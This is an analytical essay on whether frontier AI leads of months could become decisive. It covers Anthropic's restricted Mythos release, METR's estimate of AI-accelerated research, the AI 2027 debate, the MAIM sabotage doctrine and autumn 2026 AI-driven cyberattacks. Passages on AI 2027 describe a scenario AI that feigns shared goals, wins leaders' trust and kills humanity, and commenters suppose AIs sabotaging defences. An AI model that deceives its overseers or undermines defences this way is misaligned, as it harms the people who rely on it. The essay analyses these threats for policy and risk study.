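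Frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If better methods multiply its effect by another 1.4 to 2.3 a year, as the estimates that Pilz and colleagues cite imply, effective compute grows 7 to 11 times a year. At that rate, a tenfold limit would hold a lead to roughly 11 to 14 months of progress. Most measured lags are already shorter than that, so the rule would change little today, but it would be a safeguard if one developer began to pull far ahead. Only rival developers would receive the weights, so the rule would also carry less risk of misuse than publishing them, provided every buyer kept them secure.

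### Mythos Preview and the organisations left out

A developer can also widen the gap on purpose, for safety. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company wanted defenders to repair such flaws before other developers had similar models. The company named twelve participating organisations, including itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and also gave access to more than 40 others that maintain critical software.

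The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that European authorities could see almost nothing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, while Britain was already running its own tests. Several large American banks reportedly had access by late April. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe told Reuters that they knew of no European financial institution that did, according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026). People familiar with the plans told Reuters that European banks might get access within days or weeks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon* (2026). The banks were still waiting in mid-May, and Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) called this "the real sovereignty problem in European payments". By then, Anthropic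 had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools; about 200 had them. It said it could not release the model to everyone because it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and, as far as it knew, so did every other developer.

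Then the US government widened the gap further. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its newest models on national security grounds. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the Mythos preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was cut off. By 27 June Anthropic had been cleared to restore the later Mythos 5 to certain American organisations, according to *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (Euronews, 2026).

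The EU negotiated for access to Mythos 5, and its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the model in September (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The EU got access three months after the model's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). In October Anthropic opened a wider programme that security professionals can apply to, with three levels of access.

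The organisations left out still gained something, because everyone who uses a major browser or operating system benefits when its maker repairs a flaw the model found. But a bank also runs its own software, which no Glasswing partner was going to check. Excluded regulators had to judge the danger from what Anthropic chose to tell them.

Restricting the release was probably right in April, when publishing the model would have given attackers the same tool before anyone had repaired the flaws. The choice of partners is harder to defend, because the most useful early partners are those whose software the most people depend on, and nationality is a poor guide to that. The delay also used up much of the head start. ENISA could test Mythos 5 only about five months after the preview, roughly as long as Z.ai took to produce GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete exploits.

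## Whether a lead of months could become decisive

Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview lasted about five months. The company used it to get software fixed, but another developer could use such a lead to gain power. If a lead of months can't be turned into lasting dominance, today's gaps are much less dangerous than people who fear a wide gap believe.

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he defined it as advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". A company could have the world's best model and most of the customers and still fall far short of this standard.

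*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the argument that AI could meet the standard. AGI would automate most or all work. Large groups of AI systems working together would then speed up economic growth and technology, and a big enough economic and technological advantage would become a military one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in 2024. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". He argued that a lead of months might be enough, because once AI systems were doing AI research, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond any human.

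### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Aschenbrenner's claim depends on how fast the leader is improving. If capability doubles every *T* months, a follower that is *L* months behind has 2^(−*L*/*T*) of the leader's capability:

| Capability doubles every | Follower 3 months behind | Follower 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 84% | 71% |
| 6 months | 71% | 50% |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% |
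| 2 months | 35% | 12.5% |
| 1 month | 12.5% | 1.6% (1/64) |

A follower could stay exactly six months behind and still go from having half the leader's capability to having 1/64 of it.

The calculation needs a measure of capability that can meaningfully double, which a benchmark score usually can't. One candidate is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, found that this length was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag would mean it could handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader's. That is a real disadvantage, but it is hard to see how a leader could conquer the world with an advantage of that size. Progress would have to get much faster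 for a lead of months to become decisive.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that progress is getting faster comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They then compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

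| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the speed-up is exactly twofold, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts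 of training a model.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the best evidence on how fast a leader is pulling away. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might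 already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Evidence of a smaller effect

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* on 29 November that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI helping researchers design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find faults.

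Kavukcuoglu's remark and the October report could both be right. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI might do a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. Three of the four Gemini 4 models also came out after Argon. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement of the overall rate of progress, so his remark is weaker evidence than the report.

AI models look weaker in tests of research skill than in Anthropic's figures. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's own tests of public models in November. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

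### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different kinds of work. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works well on such tasks, but it is much harder to use when success takes months to confirm or people disagree about what counts as success. An AI can therefore get better at coding very quickly without getting much better at deciding which experiment to run.

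Speeding up part of the work also doesn't speed up the whole by the same amount. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies researchers got more than twice as much done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, researchers who work twice as fast won't double the pace of progress if their experiments have to wait for chips. In an earlier survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing work worth only 1.4 to 2 times as much.

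Studies of released models can miss acceleration inside a company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and then progress at the old rate, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Anthropic may also have sped up more than Google. METR warns that its baseline period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster than it is.

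AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, though by how much is uncertain. An AI that improves itself without people is still a long way off. Denain told Lambert in September that the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published were not strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. One of the most striking was that OpenAI researchers' spending on Codex, the company's coding agent, was doubling every month, but he noted that some of them might just have switched from ChatGPT. METR's report has since strengthened the case that research is accelerating, but not that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

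### What faster research does to the gap

A leader that speeds up may not appear to be pulling away at first. Suppose it is six months ahead and doubles its pace, while the follower doesn't. For the next six months, the follower passes levels that the leader reached before it sped up, so the lag stays at six months even though the gap in capability doubles. The lag starts to grow only after that, reaching nine months at the end of the first year and fifteen at the end of the second.

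This gives a rough test of whether Anthropic has pulled further ahead of its followers. Open-weight models trailed by an average of three months before October 2025. If Anthropic had doubled its pace that month while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lag would have reached about eight and a half months by early December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, so either the followers have sped up too, or most of Anthropic's acceleration is in models it hasn't released.

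If a model speeds up the leader's research, an equally good model should speed up a follower's. If the follower doubles its pace on reaching the level at which the leader doubled its own, the gap in capability grows to twice its original size and then stops growing. A runaway lead would therefore require the pace to keep increasing, not just rise once.

Whether it does depends on a contest between two effects: better AI makes research faster, but further improvements get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of capability makes research twice as fast, and that the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, a leader with a constant six-month lead gets further ahead as follows:

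| Time since the start | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 1.7 times |
| 3 years | 2.7 times |
| 3½ years | 5.3 times |
| 3¾ years | 14 times |

This looks like an ordinary race for three years, but the gap then widens fivefold in nine months, even though the lag stays the same. The formula gives infinite capability after four years, so something it leaves out, such as the supply of chips or electricity, would have to slow progress before then. If each doubling took 2.5 times as much research as the last instead of 1.5, progress would slow and the gap would shrink. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

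### If progress is continuous

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer to build AGI could dominate everyone else, partly because AI may improve through many small steps. If it does, the leader's model is never much better than the one it had a few months earlier, and the runner-up will soon have something just as good. No single invention would then be decisive. A developer whose model is 5% better would have nothing comparable to the atomic bomb, which only the United States had for four years.

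The argument from continuity works well at today's pace, but continuous progress can still be fast. The curve in the last table has no jumps, yet the leader ends up 14 times as capable as a follower six months behind. The runner-up stays close only if AI improves little during the lag. People who expect recursive self-improvement think it will improve a lot in that time, so continuity alone can't settle whether a lead of months could become decisive. In direct contests such as hacking, a leader may not even need a large advantage to win.

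However, a decisive strategic advantage by definition requires the leader to be able to dominate *all* its rivals, which supports the sceptics' case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that without such an advantage, the losers could at least resist together and might catch up in time.

Whether a lead of months could become decisive also affects whether racing makes sense. On the usual view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, which can be illustrated with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each if both sides hold back, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. But the 4 and the 0 assume that the winner takes everything. If racing alone were worth less than 3 and holding back alone more than 2, each side would do better to hold back whatever the other did.

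### Factories take longer than software

A developer with much better AI would still have to use it to build something that could defeat an opponent. Suppose a weapon takes two years to design and three years to mass-produce. AI that made the design work ten times as fast would cut the total from five years to 3.2. A follower that started six months later with the same speed-up would finish 3.7 years after the leader began.

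Even after the delay, the leader still has the finished weapons to itself for six months. But its rivals have three years to notice the factories, copy the design, prepare a defence or attack first. A leader that wanted to surprise them would have to build everything in secret.

Some ways of gaining power don't require factories. An AI that finds a weakness in a rival's computers can exploit it the same day, and Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in cryptography, which shows that such discoveries are possible. A biological attack might require only one laboratory, but defending against it would mean protecting millions of buildings, so physical delays would slow the defender much more than the attacker.

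### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

These questions all arose in a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research and builds superintelligent AI that only seems to share the company's goals. The AI wins the trust of business and political leaders, then wipes out humanity with biological weapons.

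In a July 2025 reply to AI 2027, Buterin accepted the scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument, but not its last step, in which humanity has almost no defence. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) quotes his main point, that if the leading AI could cover the countryside with factories and solar farms by 2030, the runner-up should have no trouble fitting buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by the same date. On his argument, a scenario can't let the attacker build at enormous speed while defenders are limited to the pace of 2025 bureaucracy.

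Buterin wants most effort to go into "armor the sheep" defences, which make everyone harder to harm, rather than into a dominant power that hunts down every threat. He also wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. He says defenders might not win cleanly but could do far better than the scenario suggests. He acknowledges that his arguments are stronger if powerful AI takes longer to arrive.

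Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival AI could build defences against any particular attack, and that reality would probably be messier than his scenario. But he thinks a six-month lead is probably too big for defenders to overcome during such rapid progress, because the stronger AI could think of an attack they had missed or sabotage their preparations. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might take off, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that defenders six months behind should be fine if physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. He also sees this as a reason to oppose merging everyone into one AGI project.

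Davidson and Kokotajlo are partly talking about different attacks. Davidson's point is convincing if the attacker needs an army of robots, but much less so if it needs only software or a virus. Kokotajlo's figure of six months is also a guess. By the formula above, a defender six months behind has half the attacker's capability if capability doubles every six months, and an eighth if it doubles every two months.

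The other main objection is that the defenders' AI might not be on their side. Abram Demski, another commenter, argues that the best AI systems in the scenario all belong to one coalition, which could fail to produce the crucial defences or produce bad ones. Even having hundreds of companies might not solve this, because they would train their models with similar methods and data. Davidson replies that a developer could ask human experts for their best ideas and become suspicious if its AI had missed them. Kokotajlo doubts this would work, since people rarely agree that the absence of a project proves bad intentions.

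Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, questions whether anyone would build the defences in time. He points out that AI chatbots have drawn some people into delusions, yet nobody had built an AI beforehand to talk them out of it. This is a fair warning against assuming that people build useful defences as soon as they can, though they would presumably try harder if they faced extinction.

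Kokotajlo says he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may be about that close now. But at least one would also need trustworthy AI, and he expects making AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

This dispute is about AI that has escaped human control. If the attacker were a company or state in control of its AI, a rival's AI would have no obvious reason to join in, and Buterin's argument would be stronger. The argument would still fail for a country that rented its AI from the attacker, because its defences would depend on the attacker's models. Such a country might be safer running a somewhat weaker open-weight model on its own machines.

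## Whether a gap between states deters conflict or provokes it

A country that fears a rival's lead can build defences, but it can also attack while it still has a chance of winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to AGI. Such a war only requires a state to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AGI would let its rival dominate it. A growing gap can therefore be dangerous even if the leader never intends to use its advantage.

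### Acting now or waiting

Suppose that a state values its independence at 1 and domination by a rival at 0. An attack on the rival's AI projects has a 60% chance of preserving its independence. If the attack fails, the rival dominates it. The attack costs 0.2 either way, so attacking is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Waiting is worth 1 minus the chance that the rival both gets a decisive lead and uses it:

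| Chance of a decisive lead | Chance the rival would use it | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 0.82 | Wait |
| 50% | 90% | 0.55 | Wait |
| 80% | 90% | 0.28 | Attack |
| 80% | 50% | 0.60 | Wait |

The last two rows differ only in the rival's intentions, so a believable promise not to dominate could prevent the war. Such promises are hard to believe because a state that becomes overwhelmingly strong no longer needs to keep its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

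The table assumes that a decision to wait is final, but the state could also wait a year, learn whether the rival will get a decisive lead, and then decide. In the third row, if an attack would still have a 60% chance of success next year, this plan is worth 0.52, which is better than attacking now. If the rival's defences would by then have cut the chance to 30%, the plan is worth 0.28, and attacking now is better. The pressure to attack early therefore comes more from the falling chance of success than from the size of the gap. A state that is nearly level but falling behind fast may have more reason to attack than one that has been far behind for years.

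America and China both have nuclear weapons, so the losses from an open attack by either on the other's data centres could far exceed 0.2. These weapons also make domination harder, as long as the leader's AI can't find and destroy the follower's missiles. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the fear that superintelligent AI will create opportunities for a disarming strike with the view of the analyst Edward Geist, who thinks AI may improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". If he is right, nuclear deterrence could hold and a follower could safely wait.

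### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep relations between rival states stable. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a state will see a rival's bid for superintelligent AI as a threat to its survival, whether the rival keeps control of the AI or loses it, and will therefore threaten to sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

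The threatened actions become more severe in steps:

1. Spying on the rival's AI projects.
2. Covert sabotage, such as secretly corrupting a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could be stabilising, because no state gains from trying to monopolise AI if its rivals are sure to sabotage the attempt. They want states to announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see enough of what happens inside them to prevent needless attacks.

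The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) a state threatens to attack a rival that has only trained a model. MAIM is therefore a form of preventive attack that its proponents hope will stay limited.

Covert sabotage is also much more tempting than open war. Suppose it has a 30% chance of stopping the rival and carries a loss of 0.02, with no further loss if it fails. It is then worthwhile if the chance of domination is above about 7%, compared with 60% for the open attack. This low threshold makes the threat of sabotage believable, but it also gives states a reason to sabotage projects that are probably harmless. If the saboteur expected retaliation that raised the loss to 0.1, the threshold would rise to 33%.

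### Objections to MAIM

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence by sabotage requires clear red lines that states can monitor, the means and the will to carry out threats, and rivals who respond sensibly to those threats. The research institute MIRI, whose founder, Yudkowsky, wants an international moratorium on frontier AI, examines a further condition in *Refining MAIM*. There must be some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

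Detection may be the hardest part. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe one another's progress as reliably as MAIM assumes. Satellite images of a data centre don't reveal a better training method. A state could miss a real breakthrough or attack over one that hadn't happened. Supporters can answer that spies get into AI companies fairly easily, which is plausible given how poorly American companies protect their secrets. But if rivals rely on spies, better security against theft would also make it harder for them to see that nothing alarming was going on.

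Red lines are unclear because AI improves gradually and has no equivalent of a first nuclear test. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most concerned about recursive self-improvement, but even that could be hard to recognise from abroad. METR could not say precisely how much Anthropic's research had sped up, even after working inside the company.

Dispersed data centres would be harder to disable. A company can spread one training run over many distant sites and keep copies of the weights elsewhere, so an attack might destroy a few weeks of work but not the project. Supporters can reply that frontier training still needs so much equipment and electricity that it is hard to hide, and that delay may be all a follower needs. But delaying the project enough would require repeated attacks, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether repeated sabotage is viable.

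Another critique, *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM never settles into an equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour. Uncertainty about what would trigger an attack then makes miscalculation more likely. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that those words describe the bid for total dominance, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. It adds that Americans should assume Chinese analysts are just as alert to AI's strategic importance. That is a good reason to expect states to consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, but it doesn't give much reason to think they would stop at the covert steps.

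### If a clear lead keeps the peace

Some theories of war suggest that near-equality is more dangerous than a large gap. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that a dominant state deters challengers because they expect to lose, and that major wars become likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up. Applied to AI, this would make a gap of a few months the most dangerous, since both sides could hope to win and might think even a small advantage worth a risk. On safety, *Racing to the Precipice* similarly concludes that a narrow lead leaves less room for caution.

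The US government takes this view of its own lead. In a statement on 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency and two other agencies called American leadership in AI essential to the security of the country's digital infrastructure.

A large lead and a growing lead have different effects, so Organski's argument is compatible with the logic of preventive attack. A state that has been far behind for decades, and has come to no harm, is not about to lose its chance to attack. But a state that is only months ahead has to widen its lead to become that secure, and its rivals have most reason to attack while the lead is growing. Trying to establish a secure lead could therefore cause the war that the lead was meant to deter.

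### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had the only nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

America's nuclear monopoly did not give it control over Soviet behaviour. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, under which America would have given up its bombs once international controls were in place. Communists backed by Moscow seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces closed the land routes to West Berlin for almost eleven months. The monopoly did not discourage competition either. Stalin ordered a crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima, and his scientists, helped by spies, closely copied an American design.

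America's nuclear monopoly achieved so little partly because the country had few bombs, about a dozen in 1947 and around fifty a year later. America could have done terrible damage with them, but the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response, so the monopoly fell short of a decisive strategic advantage.

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the American monopoly on atomic weapons ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. President Truman's government never adopted preventive war as policy. NSC-68, a major policy review, rejected it in 1950, partly because Americans would find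 it repugnant and partly because it might not work. In September that year, the air force suspended the head of its war college after he talked publicly about bombing Soviet nuclear sites.

A leader about to lose its advantage can feel the same temptation as a follower about to be dominated. US intelligence also misjudged how long the American advantage would last. Three weeks after the Soviet test, but before the US government had confirmed it, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb.

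The comparison between AI and America's nuclear monopoly in the 1940s fails in several ways. America was four years ahead in building the bomb, whereas measured lags in AI today are in months. China can also strike American cities with nuclear weapons now, which the Soviet Union could not do then. Both differences make domination through AI look harder than domination through the bomb. But AI progress is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, which leaves traces that other countries can detect. AI progress may also speed itself up, whereas having one bomb did not make the next much easier to invent. A country that is behind can hack the leader's AI projects, while the Soviet Union had no comparable way to disable America's bombs. Finally, a single monopoly that ended without a war is too little evidence to judge how likely a war was.

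### Forty-three simulated races

No state has yet pulled far ahead in AI, so some researchers have used games to see how people might react if one did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising* held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players in four teams, which represented two states and two technology companies, such as China, the United States, Tencent and Alphabet.

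Each turn covers two years. A team decides how to use its AI researchers and takes up to two other actions, which can be secret. All teams commit before learning what the others have done. A facilitator works out the results using each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength, and sometimes dice. The race ends with AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine, and a final roll helps determine whether it is safe.

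In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind, typically a bloc of one state and its companies, attacked to stop the leader from finishing. The attacks included hacking, military force and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. Players who were behind in AI were often ahead in hacking, so they could steal the leader's work late in the game and catch up suddenly. Several teams often reached the final level of AI in the same turn, which left no single winner.

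Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about war over AI, especially an attack by a runner-up that sees a rival about to deploy its system. They concluded that an agreement protecting other states' independence is often necessary for a good outcome. This fits the fourth row of the table above, where the follower waits because it thinks the leader is less likely to dominate it. But in the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, somebody usually cheated. Openness seemed to help a little. Building up military strength was less destabilising than building up cyber strength, perhaps because players could see it.

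The games are better evidence of how states might react than of how likely each reaction is. The study reports the impressions of three facilitators, who also helped to design the game, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the study. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they don't say how many games included an attack. Players also risk much less than governments do, which might make them less careful. No team delayed its final AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators offered the choice in almost every game.

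### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

A case of one state knowing something its rivals apparently didn't became public in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that month, and VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that they had been discussing them privately with the US government since the summer. He writes that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

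The government asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared that China could steal the results. It is unclear whether every company complied. Anthropic and OpenAI have since restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. In their statement, they warn that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things.

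This was a change from July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other was on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the December weaknesses do, so publishing the methods could have helped attackers before defenders were ready.

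At least one ally learned of the secret discovery early. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said his agency heard about it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called it new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He expected that exploiting it would remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals.

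For some months, the United States could prepare for a danger that most other countries didn't know about, and it chose which of them to tell. The same knowledge could help a government read other countries' messages. It would be most useful to a state with a lot of compute, which again favours America. But the advantage is far from domination. Britain has not brought forward its end-of-2030 deadline for moving the most important systems to post-quantum cryptography, the newer standards that these weaknesses don't affect. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses such encryption.

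The case is awkward for MAIM, because if China really didn't know, a rival failed to notice an important advance for months. It is more reassuring about preventive attack, because a country that fears American codebreaking can adopt the new public standards, which is far cheaper and safer than bombing a data centre. Segal, in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, calls the coordination between companies and government a positive sign, but notes that switching is expensive and disruptive and that many operators have probably put off thinking about it. Governments excluded from that coordination may view it less favourably, and now that they know such weaknesses exist, they have a reason to look for them.

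New encryption protects only messages sent after the switch. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Whoever first learns to exploit the weaknesses in the old encryption could read the data they have already recorded, even after everyone has switched.

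## What happened as capable models became widely available

Few people know how to exploit the encryption weaknesses, but anyone can now download a model that is good at ordinary hacking. If wide access is dangerous, the harm should appear first in computer security, because hacking requires no laboratory or factory. AI-assisted attacks did become much more common in autumn 2026, but it is less clear how far open-weight models were responsible.

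### The autumn 2026 attacks

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency pointed to attack frameworks, software that directs AI agents through a break-in. Security teams originally used such frameworks to test their defences. Attackers now combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models.

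The NCSC described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future frameworks may be stealthier.

Japan has the clearest numbers. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the privacy regulator's count of reports of unauthorised access to personal data:

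| Period | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6.3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

Companies sent in fewer than 200 reports of attacks a month in the spring and summer, then 830 in 16 days. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on Nippon.com, describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools.

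The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, saying that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, since at least October. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wants organisations to automate basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials, and have staff review it afterwards. Waiting for a person to approve each step would give the attacking agents too much time.

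### What else could explain the rise

The British and American warnings use the words "marked" and "numerous" instead of figures, so nobody can compare them with earlier years. Japan's regulator publishes figures, but it counts breaches whether or not the attacker used AI, and it leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. It also records breaches when companies report them, which may be some time after the attack.

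One break-in can also produce many reports. A December headline on Nippon.com, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), points to attacks through suppliers. A successful attack on a supplier that held data for 50 companies could add 50 reports to the count. Some of October's jump could therefore reflect a few such attacks.

News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that the Japanese language used to protect companies from foreign hackers, and that AI has removed this protection. This change may well explain some of the longer-term rise. But AI models have been able to write good Japanese for years, so it doesn't explain why reports increased fivefold between September and October.

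The spread of attack frameworks fits the timing better. The FBI says various attackers have used one called ARTEX since at least August. Its author withdrew it on 8 October, but copies and a paid edition remained in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The withdrawal failed because other people already had copies, which is also why a developer can't recall released model weights. A good framework can make an existing model much more useful to an attacker, so attacks could have risen in the autumn even if nobody had released a stronger model.

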